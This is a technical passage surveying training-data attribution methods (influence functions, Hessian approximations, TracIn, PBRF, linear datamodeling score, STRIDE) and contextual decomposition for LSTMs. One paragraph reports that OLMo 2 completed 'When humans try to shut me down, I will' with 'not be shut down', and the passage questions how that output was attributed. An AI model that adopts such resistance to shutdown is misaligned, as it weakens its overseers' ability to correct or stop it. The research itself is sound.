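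A point's leverage is its share of the total curvature, here x²/Σx², or 1/6 for (1, 1) and 2/3 for (2, 6). In linear regression, the actual shift equals the predicted shift divided by one minus the leverage, which gives 0.25/(5/6) = 0.30 for (1, 1) and −0.33/(1/3) = −1.0 for (2, 6). High leverage also makes a point look better fitted. The full model misses (2, 6) by 1, but a model trained without that point misses it by 3.

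Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, generalize this correction. For each example, they recompute the curvature without it and take one Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the remaining loss. In logistic regression and similar models, this again amounts to dividing the ordinary influence by one minus the leverage, so it needs no further matrix inversion. The parameter shifts in the three-point example become exact because the loss is quadratic. Multiplying the corrected shift of −1.0 by the test gradient still underestimates the change in test loss, giving +0.5, whereas recomputing the loss at θ = 1.5 gives the true change of +1.0.

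Rubinstein and Hopkins tested their rescaled scores on logistic regression models for image, text and audio features, removing between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training data. The ordinary influence scores typically underestimated the effects of removal, and the rescaled ones came much closer. The correction factor always exceeds 1. If it is similar for most examples, it enlarges the scores without reordering them, which explains why ordinary scores so often have the right order but the wrong size. On a cat-and-dog dataset the factors evidently differed, since the ordinary scores put whole groups of examples in the wrong order. The ordinary and rescaled scores agree when examples greatly outnumber parameters or the penalty on large parameters is strong. Rubinstein and Hopkins did not test neural networks trained end to end, and their method still needs the inverse Hessian.

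### Outliers at the top of the list

Examples that the model fits badly have large gradients, so they tend to get high influence scores for many different predictions. Barshan and colleagues listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images, using a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Together, the lists contained only 4,869 different images, and the network gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. Such a list helps an engineer look for labelling errors, but it does little to explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a frog.

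Barshan and colleagues therefore divide each score by a measure of the example's overall effect on the model. One version divides by the length of the parameter shift, and another by the square root of the example's influence on itself. The lists then contained about 26,430 different images with an average probability of 0.928. Sindlinger and colleagues scale both gradients to unit length after correcting for curvature, which gives the same ranking as the second version. But the scaled score no longer predicts how much the loss would change, so it is suitable for choosing examples to show someone but not for estimating the effect of deleting them.

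### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, which is too large to invert directly. The Hessian of a neural network also has flat and downward-curving directions, which cause problems even for methods that never compute the full matrix. Koh and Liang use damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the inverse for a direction with curvature 0.001 falls from 1,000 to about 91, while the inverse for a direction with curvature 2 barely changes. Damping makes the calculation stable, but the scores then depend on λ. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that too small a value makes the scores much less accurate, and notes that λ is hard to tune without a clear ground truth.

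Most later methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but leaves out the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. For the usual losses, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For classifiers and language models, it equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of the gradient's outer product with itself when labels are drawn from the model's predicted probabilities.

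**Iterative solvers.** The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient, and one such product serves for all training examples. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without writing the matrix out. Koh and Liang's first solver, conjugate gradients, uses such multiplications to search for the vector that H would turn into the test gradient. Their second, now usually called LiSSA, starts with the test gradient v and repeats

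s ← v + (I − H)s

using the curvature of one randomly chosen training example at each step. With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and v = 1, the values run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. For a digit classifier with 55,000 training images, ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate scores.

The solver converges slowly in nearly flat directions. If the curvature is 0.01, the answer should be 100, but the first 100 terms add up to only about 63. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that stopping early acts like extra damping. The solver also has to start again for every new test example.

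**Gradient similarity.** GradSim, the approximation that needs the least computation, treats the curvature as equal in all directions. Its score is the similarity between the gradients of the training and test examples, usually after a random projection has compressed both. Ignoring differences in curvature can change the ranking of training examples. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 4 and 0.25, and the test gradient is (1, 1). By similarity, a training example with gradient (2, 0) scores 2 and one with gradient (0, 1) scores 1. With the inverse Hessian, the scores are 0.5 and 4, so the order reverses.

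Koh and Liang compare influence estimates with and without the Hessian for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Because no pixel value is negative, leaving out the Hessian makes every 7 in the training data look helpful for recognising a 7 and every 1 look harmful. With the Hessian, many of the 7s turn out to be harmful.

**TrackStar** estimates curvature from the compressed gradients by averaging the product of each gradient with itself over the training data. It mixes in the same average over the test queries, so that directions common to all queries count for less. The method needs only one pass over the training gradients. But it computes them from the actual training labels rather than labels drawn from the model's predictions, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that the resulting matrix only loosely approximates the true curvature.

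K-FAC approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix one layer at a time and ignores curvature between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of the parameters is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC assumes the two are statistically independent, so it can describe the layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for inputs and one for output gradients. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million parameters and a curvature matrix of 5.6 trillion entries, but the two small matrices together have only 10 million. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and remeasures the curvature along each one in another pass over the data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to extend influence scores to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

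Evidence is mixed on whether the second pass is worthwhile. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared approximations by how well they predicted the effects of retraining. More accurate curvature approximations generally gave better scores. K-FAC's independence assumption reduced accuracy the most, and EK-FAC recovered part of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically in GPT-2-type language models, with correlations of at least 0.97. They tested whether the top-ranked sentences contained a relevant grammatical pattern, a test less sensitive to the exact scores than predicting the effects of retraining.

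The method of applying the curvature to compressed gradients made a larger difference. Two methods agreed closely with each other, but their correlation with a third, which simplifies the query gradients instead, was only 0.20 to 0.75. The comparison covered just 16 pairs of queries for each pattern, but it suggests that implementation details can matter more than a refinement in the theory.

### Methods that follow the training run

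The scores so far are all computed from the finished model, whereas TracIn uses gradients from the training run. At each step that used example z, it takes the dot product of the gradient of the loss on z and the gradient of the test loss, then multiplies it by the learning rate. The sum over these steps estimates how much they reduced the test loss.

The regression shows how this can differ from influence. If training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and visits (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6) once each, the gradient at the first step is −1 for (1, 1) and −3 for the test point (1, 3), so (1, 1) scores +0.3 and counts as helpful. The influence function, applied to the fully trained model, counted it as harmful. The two results are compatible because every point pulls θ up from 0 towards the test point's ideal value of 3, and (1, 1) pulls it down only once θ has passed 1.

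TracIn also doesn't account for how later steps offset earlier ones. The run above ends at θ = 1.374. Without the first step it would end at 1.32, with a test loss 0.089 higher rather than 0.3 higher. The SGD-influence method accounts for this by multiplying a step's effect by (1 − learning rate × curvature) for each later step. Here the factors are 0.9 and 0.6, so the effect on θ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.054, and the predicted change in test loss is 0.088.

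The general form of this calculation is unrolled differentiation, which differentiates the final parameters through every step of the training run. If r is the effect on the parameters so far, each step replaces it with (I − ηH)r, where η is the learning rate, and adds a new contribution whenever z is in the batch. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) reports that unrolled differentiation tends to work better than influence functions but takes more computation. SOURCE approximates the calculation, and MAGIC is a related method. Sindlinger and colleagues consider SOURCE and MAGIC more promising than influence functions for predicting the effect of removing an example, but left them out of their experiments because both methods scale poorly to many test queries.

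The two approaches converge if training continues for long enough. With the full dataset in every batch, r stops changing when Hr = ∇L(z), which gives r = H⁻¹∇L(z), the same expression as in the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for random batches. Their proof requires the learning rate to shrink suitably and training to settle at a local minimum, but it doesn't assume that the loss has only one minimum. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two sets of predictions rose to about 90 percent late in training. The result gives less reason to expect agreement for a language model whose developers stop training early.

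Tracing the training run helps only if the formula matches the optimiser. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, while developers train most current models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update and carries momentum from step to step. The paper derives a version for AdamW and compares its scores with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single update. For GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate tested. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The remaining errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the update, so these methods are least reliable for examples used early in a long run.

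### What damped influence functions estimate

The usual target for all these scores is the leave-one-out effect. For neural networks, Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions estimate something else. They trace the mismatch to five sources, three of which are differences in the question:

- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, whereas the influence calculation starts from the trained ones. A network has many minima, so the two can end in different places even with the same data.
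- Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Further training without z then changes the model mainly because it is further training.

The other two are ordinary errors, one from the straight-line approximation and one from the imperfect solver. In experiments with small networks for images, text and tables, these errors were much smaller than the three differences in the question.

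Bae and colleagues then define a target that leaves only these two errors, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters that minimises

average change in the training predictions − ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ_s‖²

where θ_s are the parameters at the end of training, and a quantity called the Bregman divergence measures the change in predictions. In plain terms, the PBRF describes how the network would change if it had to do worse on z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they are now. For the regression with (2, 6) removed and a large damping of λ = 1, the influence function predicts a shift of −0.22. The PBRF gives −0.40, and retraining gives −1.0.

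For five networks trained on images of digits, the correlation between influence scores and changes in test loss ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 when the changes were computed with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and from −0.55 to 0.45 when the networks were retrained from scratch. Each comparison used only 20 deleted examples, and the rank correlation with the PBRF was as low as 0.52 for one network, so a few large values may account for some of the agreement. Koh and Liang had earlier found a correlation of 0.86 with retraining for a convolutional network, but they restarted from the trained parameters, looked only at the 100 most influential examples, and used a network with 2,616 parameters.

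Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one retraining answers, and that the PBRF can replace retraining as the standard for judging them. Later work has adopted this standard, including *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the joint influence of several examples. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, object that the PBRF's unusual objective was made to resemble influence functions. A high correlation with the PBRF shows that the approximations work, but not that they measure what a user wants to know. This may hardly matter when the user is looking for mislabelled examples, because any score that ranks them near the top is enough. It matters a great deal for a claim that a model would not have produced some sentence without a particular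 document, because the claim is about a model that never saw the document, while the PBRF keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to its present state.

### Random retraining and groups of examples

Leave-one-out effects are also hard to measure. Training starts from random parameters and visits the data in random order, so two runs on the same dataset give different models. Suppose that removing a review raises the average test loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. Making the difference twice its standard error would take about 3,200 runs with the review and 3,200 without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe leave-one-out as noisy rather than broken. A low correlation between influence scores and the results of a single retrained model may be due more to this noise than to errors in the scores.

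One proposed method estimates how a training example changes the whole distribution of trained models, including both their average prediction and how much they differ from each other. In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest overall effect barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions much less certain. A different example had the largest effect on the average.

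The scores also vary randomly between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that reshuffling the training data substantially changes the scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a relative of influence functions that compresses the gradients). A list of influential examples from one trained model therefore partly reflects that particular run, which is acceptable for questions about that model but not about the dataset.

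Even without noise, leave-one-out effects miss the combined effect of several examples. Adding a second copy of (2, 6) to the regression changes the best fit to θ = 2.7. Removing only one copy then moves θ by −0.2, but removing both moves it by −1.2, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to a third of the joint effect. Large text collections repeat the same facts many times, so removing one document that states a fact may barely change the model, even if the model could not have learned the fact with all such documents removed.

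A group's influence score is the sum of its members' scores, so it has the same problem. The rescaled version accounts for the curvature that each example contributes alone, but not for the curvature that several examples contribute together. For linear regression with random data, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that the rescaled version stays accurate while the number of removed examples is well below n/√d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of parameters. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 parameters, n/√d is 200.

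*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers models whose behaviour helps determine the data they receive next. Retraining such a model on the recorded data with one example removed would give the wrong estimate of that example's influence, because some of the later data would never have existed without it.

### Measuring sensitivity by further training

Wei and colleagues start from a common situation in which someone has the finished model and its training data but cannot repeat the training. How much an example contributed is then impossible to establish, so they ask how sensitive the finished model is to it. Their standard is further training. They continue training the model on the full dataset, do the same without the example, and compare the outputs:

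sensitivity to z = average of [output after further training without z − output after further training with all data]

Subtracting the result of further training on all the data removes the effect of training for longer, and averaging over random orders of the data reduces the noise. Unlike the PBRF, this measure uses an ordinary training objective. Wei and colleagues show that gradient similarity and the various influence functions all approximate this measure. Gradient similarity uses a linear approximation of the loss around the finished model, while influence functions also account for the loss's curvature.

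The study compared the estimates of eight methods with the results of further training on tables, images and text, averaged over 100 random orders. On tables, gradient similarity agreed well with short further training, but the agreement faded as training continued. Influence functions kept their agreement better over longer training but never matched gradient similarity's best. The regression example suggests why gradient similarity does well at first. If further training uses a learning rate of 0.1 and leaves out the point (2, 6), the first step moves θ by −0.07, in proportion to that point's gradient. The shift is −0.50 after ten steps and eventually reaches −1.0. The curvature doesn't affect the first step, but it determines where θ ends up.

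Agreement was much lower for every method on the image and text models. Wei and colleagues suggest that, for these models, the approximations may not count as similar to further training at all. Their standard also depends on how long the further training lasts, and they do not settle how long it should be. The length affects the result because a short run mostly reflects the gradients at the finished model, while a long one comes closer to retraining from the current parameters.

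## Checking influence scores against retraining

Since leave-one-out effects are so hard to measure, a more practical check is to remove all the data that carry some property, so that the model loses an ability, and then see whether the influence scores point to the removed data. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with language models that they trained from scratch. The check has four steps:

1. Choose a property that a filter can detect and that a model plausibly learns from particular sentences, such as the use of "himself" and "herself". Split the training data into the sentences that carry the property and the rest.
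2. Train one model on all the data and another, with the same starting parameters, on the rest alone.
3. Test both models on pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Keep the pairs that the full model passes and the filtered model fails, since success on them seems to depend on the removed sentences.
4. For each of these pairs, rank the training sentences by their influence on the full model and count how many of the top ten carry the property. This share is the precision in the top ten.

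The last step ranks training sentences by contrast, which is a sentence's influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Suppose a training sentence about an injured boy scores 0.30 on both test sentences, while one containing "himself" scores 0.25 on the correct one and 0.05 on the incorrect one. The sentence with "himself" ranks higher because its contrast is 0.20 and the other's is 0, even though the other has more influence on the correct test sentence.

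### Recovering grammar and facts

The models were of the GPT-2 type, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. Sindlinger and colleagues tested four grammatical patterns:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"
- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself"
- question order, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"
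- negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that need a negation or something similar, as in "I'm not playing anymore"

They also tested facts, such as which country a city is the capital of. Only 601 of the 7,731 facts in their benchmark had both halves appear together in at least ten sentences of Common Corpus, so they trained another model on Wikipedia, where 3,221 facts did. A model got credit for a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings.

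They scored a sample of about 5 million sentences to limit the computation. They compared GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that does not use the model. BM25 favours texts that share rare words with the query. The table gives results for the models trained on the most data. "Lost" counts the test items that only the full model got right, and "gained" counts those that only the filtered model got right.

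| Property removed | Full model correct | Filtered model correct | Lost | Gained | Best precision in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| Question order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 | 35% |
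| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 | 26% |

Even the lowest of these precisions is far above chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1 percent of each corpus. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar on facts. GradSim was usually the weakest, although it beat TrackStar on question order, 37 percent to 15 percent.

Some of the low precision seems to come from the check itself, judging by the "gained" column. The filtered model got 103 reflexive pairs right that the full model got wrong, though removing data should not teach a model anything. The two models saw their data in different orders, and chance differences of this kind must also account for some of the 354 losses. For facts, removing sentences about Warsaw also removes Warsaw as a competing answer for other countries' capitals, which can lead the model to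 answer "Prague" correctly for the Czech Republic. Where an item changed for such reasons, the full model did not rely on the removed sentences, so influence scores that fail to find them are not wrong. Precision was highest for the two properties with almost no gains, which fits this explanation, but six rows are too few to be sure.

The choice of test items also affects the result. By default, a model's preference depends on each sentence's total probability, which favours shorter sentences, and the tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexives whole. When Sindlinger and colleagues corrected for length, the number of usable reflexive pairs fell from 354 to 222 and K-FAC's precision rose from 30 to 46 percent. For negative polarity items, the same correction left only eight pairs.

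BM25 recovered the removed reflexive sentences with 100 percent precision and matched the best influence method on question order. The design of the test made the reflexive result almost inevitable. The filter removed sentences by looking for reflexive words, and the two test sentences differ only in the reflexive word, so the BM25 contrast amounts to searching for the word that the filter searched for. The result shows that keyword search can find the removed sentences, but not that it can identify what a model learned from. For facts, the contrast between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" reduces to "France" against "Germany", so BM25 returned sentences that mention France without Paris. It did worse than the influence methods on facts and on the other two grammatical patterns.

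### Errors or indirect evidence

A sentence without the target property may be ranked near the top by mistake, or the model may have learned from it indirectly. For the facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten named only one of the two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19 percent named both. A few others expressed the same relation between different entities, such as another country and its capital.

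Not all the single-entity sentences should count as errors. Only sentences naming both entities counted as hits, but for entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, the filter had also removed sentences naming just one. Some of the "misses" were therefore among the data whose removal made the model lose the fact. A model can also answer correctly because it has seen "France" often and rates it as a likely country, and single mentions contribute to that.

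In grammar, most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the full pattern had part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but links a masculine pronoun to "boy". The filters are also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, only 62 percent of the sentences that the question-order filter selected had the pattern, and the filter missed 38 percent of the sentences that had it.

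Reading a training sentence to judge its relevance cannot show whether it affected the model. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for an effect by using influence scores to choose which sentences to remove, then measuring what the model lost. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five models of 67 million parameters, trained on the same 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and identical except for their starting parameters. For each phenomenon, they ranked every sentence by influence, excluded those that hand-written filters recognised as direct examples, and selected the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They then retrained each model without these sentences, using the same starting parameters and keeping the remaining sentences in the same order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths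 and similar word frequencies.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones in all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Dai and colleagues measured it on sentence pairs they had not used in the scoring. Removing one phenomenon's sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 on the others, so the sentences helped mainly with their own phenomenon. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones, which is further evidence that the influence scores capture more than shared words.

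Direct examples made up at most 34.1 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon, with a median of 5.7 percent, so the modest precision in the earlier check looks less like a failure. The comparison is loose, however, because ten of the phenomena have fewer than 60,000 direct examples in the whole corpus, which made a low share partly unavoidable. Which sentences count as direct also depends on the filter. For reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause, the indirect evidence includes "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," which many linguists would call an ordinary reflexive and a fairly direct example.

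The largest losses occurred in phenomena that the models had barely learned. In one, the full models scored only 31 percent, which is below chance. Removing data may only have changed their preferences among the benchmark's sentence templates. The experiment also tests sentences in groups of 60,000, so it shows that highly ranked sentences matter together, but not that any particular sentence in a top-ten list does.

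Both studies used small models. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained and scored with a single random seed, so nobody knows how much their precision figures would vary between runs. Dai and colleagues repeated everything with five sets of starting parameters, which makes the direction of their result much more reliable, but they kept the order of the data fixed. Earlier work on influence in larger language models found that the top-ranked texts shared fewer words with the query, so the balance between direct and indirect evidence may well differ in those models.

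### The linear datamodeling score

Both checks need a property that someone can filter for, but the linear datamodeling score (LDS) doesn't. It measures how well influence scores predict the results of retraining on arbitrary subsets of the data. Suppose four training reviews A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 2, 1 and −2 for a test review, where a positive score marks a helpful example. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores. The retraining results, which are made up for this example, come from training a model on each pair of reviews and measuring its loss on the test review.

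| Reviews used | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | 0.35 | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 |
| A, D | 2 | 4 | 0.45 | 3 |
| B, D | 0 | 5 | 0.60 | 5 |
| C, D | −1 | 6 | 0.80 | 6 |

The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, averaged over many test inputs. Here four subsets are each ranked one place off, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (6 × 35), or 0.89. One possible reason for such a mismatch is that A and B are near-copies, so having both adds little. Because the LDS uses only ranks, scores that are all ten times too small can still get a perfect result, so a user who needs the size of an effect has to check it separately.

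*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) used the LDS to compare attribution methods on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The paper's own method, also called STRIDE, avoids gradients with respect to the model's parameters. It divides the training data into overlapping subsets and, for each subset, trains a small add-on that shifts the frozen model's logits. The add-on must improve predictions on the subset's text while leaving predictions on other text almost unchanged, so it imitates the effect of extra training on that subset. To explain an output, STRIDE applies each add-on in turn and records the change in loss. It then looks for a short list of training examples whose scores add up to the recorded changes. Like SPEX, it relies on being able to recover a few large values among many from a much smaller number of group totals. In the largest setting, 1,000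 subsets covered about 11.4 million examples.

STRIDE had the highest LDS on all four models, but only 0.16 to 0.18. LoGRA, a version of influence functions with compressed gradients, reached 0.11 to 0.13, and TF-IDF, a keyword method similar to BM25, reached 0.08 to 0.10. Random variation between the retrained models may lower all these scores. Even so, the best available ranking of subsets was only weakly related to the retraining results. STRIDE's advantage may also be partly due to its design, because Dagli and colleagues train the add-ons to have additive effects, which the LDS assumes. In a separate test, they trained briefly on the top-ranked examples and compared the result with training on random ones. The differences were close to zero, and in two of the four models their sign changed with the number of examples used.

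Scores this weak call for caution about individual examples. Given the words "When humans try to shut me down, I will", the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 continued "not be shut down". STRIDE ranked advice to contractors about a US government shutdown as the most influential text, and Dagli and colleagues trace the model's answer to it. A simpler explanation is that the text ranked first because it shares a word with the prompt. Nobody retrained OLMo 2 without the text to check whether it affected the answer.

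They also ran a test with a known answer. They added 100 copies each of some mathematics problems to the training data of a small model, which then solved 82 to 90 percent of these leaked problems and around a tenth of the others. For 62 percent of the leaked problems, LoGRA placed the training copy among the 100 highest or the 100 lowest scores. Including the lowest scores matters because, in one model examined in detail, 12 of 45 copies were at the bottom, which would normally mean that training on a problem had made the model worse at solving it. STRIDE alone found about a third of the copies, and the two methods together found 74 percent.

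AirRep, a text encoder trained to predict influence, found 92 percent of the leaked problems. It found 94 percent of those the model had failed to memorise and 90 percent of those it had memorised, so it was detecting identical text rather than an effect on the model. BM25's perfect score on reflexives may also reflect matching text rather than influence. Text search is the better tool for checking whether a benchmark question leaked into the training data, but it can't show whether the leak changed the model's answers.

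### Replaying a single training run

Random variation between training runs affects all these checks to some degree. Deng and colleagues avoid most of it by replaying one recorded run with the same batches in the same order, but leaving the example out of a single update. The two runs then differ only because of that omission and tiny numerical effects. This check is narrower than usual because it measures the example's effect in only one update, and an example normally takes part in several.

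The learning rate mattered most for a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, where the correlation between the scores and the replayed effects fell from 0.79 at a rate of 0.00001 to 0.09 at 0.001. At every learning rate Deng and colleagues tried, the scores ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when the batch came near the end of training. They also derived an estimate of each score's error that needs no retraining. On two small networks, its correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a person could use it to set aside the least reliable scores.

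### Signs of a bad ranking

Most users cannot retrain the model they want to explain, but some problems are visible in the rankings themselves.

The same few training examples may rank highest for every query. You can check for this by computing the top ten examples for a hundred unrelated queries and counting how many of the 1,000 results are distinct. If only a few dozen are, the list describes the model as a whole and not the output in question. The usual cause is examples with very large gradients, and the remedy is to normalise the scores. Barshan and colleagues confirmed that this helps by retraining a digit classifier. Removing the top example from an ordinary ranking changed the model's parameters, and its losses across the training set, about ten times as much as removing the top example from a normalised one.

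Scaling every gradient to the same length can give short texts too much weight, because a text of three words then counts as much as a long paragraph. In the Wikipedia model, 22 percent of the top-ranked texts for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation. Comparing the lengths of the top-ranked texts with those in the whole corpus will show whether short texts are over-represented. If they are heavily over-represented, it makes sense to drop the fragments or to rank texts only against others of similar length.

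Sometimes the top examples match the topic of the query but have nothing to do with the answer. The remedy is to contrast the right answer with a plausible wrong one, as in the reflexive example. This raised precision substantially for reflexives and negative polarity items, but for quantifiers, question order and facts, influence on the correct answer alone worked nearly as well. The contrast requires knowing which answer is right, or at least which alternative is of interest.

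With many pairs, Dai and colleagues combine the contrasts in a single loss, −log σ(m), where m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The gradient weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the model gives both sentences equal probability (m = 0) and about 0.02 when it favors the correct one by a margin of 4. The scores therefore mainly reflect preferences that training data could still change.

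If the ranking changes with the random seed, the best remedy is to score several models trained from different starting points and keep the examples that rank highly in most of them. This may be practical for a fine-tuned model, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. Where retraining isn't practical, larger groups of examples are safer to interpret than individual ones. For example, a user might report that many of the top 500 reviews contain "not very" rather than name one review as the source of the prediction.

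## Splitting a prediction with contextual decomposition

Finding that many influential reviews contain "not very" suggests where a sentiment model learned the phrase, but not how the model combines it with "good". Contextual decomposition addresses that question by following a chosen phrase through the network's own arithmetic. Murdoch and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Choose a phrase within the input, such as "very good" in "not very good".
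2. Write each value inside the network as β + γ. The relevant part, β, comes from the phrase alone. The irrelevant part, γ, comes from everything else, including any joint effect of the phrase and other words.
3. Carry both parts through every layer, using rules that keep their sum equal to the value the network computed.
4. At the output, multiply the final β by the output layer's weights. This gives the phrase's score for each class, in units of the logit.

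Scoring a different phrase requires repeating the steps with a different starting β. For a two-class sentiment model, Murdoch and colleagues subtract the negative class's score from the positive class's, so a positive number means positive sentiment.

Multiplication by weights W is easy to split because it turns β + γ into Wβ + Wγ, with no joint term. Multiplying two values together or applying a curved function such as tanh is harder to split because it creates joint effects of the phrase and its context. A rule has to assign those effects to one part or divide them between the two.

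### Rules for an LSTM

An LSTM keeps a memory c and updates it at each word:

new c = f × old c + i × g

Here g is the new material, i is the input gate and f is the forget gate. The network computes all three from the current word, its previous state and a bias, which is a constant set by training.

Murdoch and colleagues write each of these values as a sum of shares and then multiply out the products. Suppose the network has read "not" and is now reading "good", the chosen phrase. The made-up shares below add up to 0.7 for i and 0.3 for g.

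| | g from "good": 0.8 | g from "not": −0.6 | g from bias: 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i from "good": 0.3 | 0.24 (β) | −0.18 (γ) | 0.03 (β) |
| i from "not": −0.1 | −0.08 (γ) | 0.06 (γ) | −0.01 (γ) |
| i from bias: 0.5 | 0.40 (β) | −0.30 (γ) | 0.05 (γ) |

A product goes to β if it involves only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias. Products that involve "not" go to γ, and so does the product of the two biases. This gives a β of 0.67 and a γ of −0.46, which sum to 0.21, the same as 0.7 × 0.3.

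The same rule applies to the old memory. The new β includes the old β multiplied by the parts of the forget gate that come from the phrase and the bias, and the remaining products go to γ.

The LSTM then computes its state as o × tanh(c), where o is the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues split the tanh but multiply both parts by the whole of o, including the influence of other words on it. They report that splitting o as well did not improve the results.

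### Splitting a curved function

An averaging rule computes each gate's shares by applying Shapley's idea to the inputs of a single function. Suppose the phrase contributes 1 to the input of a tanh and the rest contributes −2.

| Order of arrival | Share of the phrase | Share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| phrase first | tanh(1) − tanh(0) = 0.76 | tanh(−1) − tanh(1) = −1.52 |
| rest first | tanh(−1) − tanh(−2) = 0.20 | tanh(−2) − tanh(0) = −0.96 |
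| Average | 0.48 | −1.24 |

The averages sum to −0.76, which is tanh(−1). The share of −1.24 is outside tanh's range of −1 to 1, so a share need not be a value the function could output.

In an LSTM, these functions have at most four inputs, so averaging over every order is easy. When one of the inputs is a bias, Murdoch and colleagues use only the orders in which the bias comes first, because they saw better results that way.

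Image networks mostly use a simpler function, the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. With inputs β = 1 and γ = −2, the neuron's output is ReLU(−1), or 0. The phrase (here, an image patch) raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so the averaging rule gives output shares of β = 0.5 and γ = −0.5. Singh and colleagues instead apply the ReLU to β alone, which gives β = 1, and assign the remainder, −1, to γ. Both pairs sum to the correct output, but the patch's share is twice as large under the second rule.

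The rules also differ when the patch lowers the neuron's output. With β = −1 and γ = 2, the output is 1, but it would be 2 without the patch. The averaging rule assigns the patch −0.5. Applying the ReLU to β alone assigns it 0, so the reduction appears only in the share assigned to γ.

### Evidence from sentiment models

Murdoch and colleagues tested their method on LSTMs trained on Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film reviews with a human label for every phrase. They compared the scores for single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each word a fixed weight.

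For longer phrases, they searched SST for reviews in which a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They then measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, from 0 (no separation in the right direction) to 1 (complete separation).

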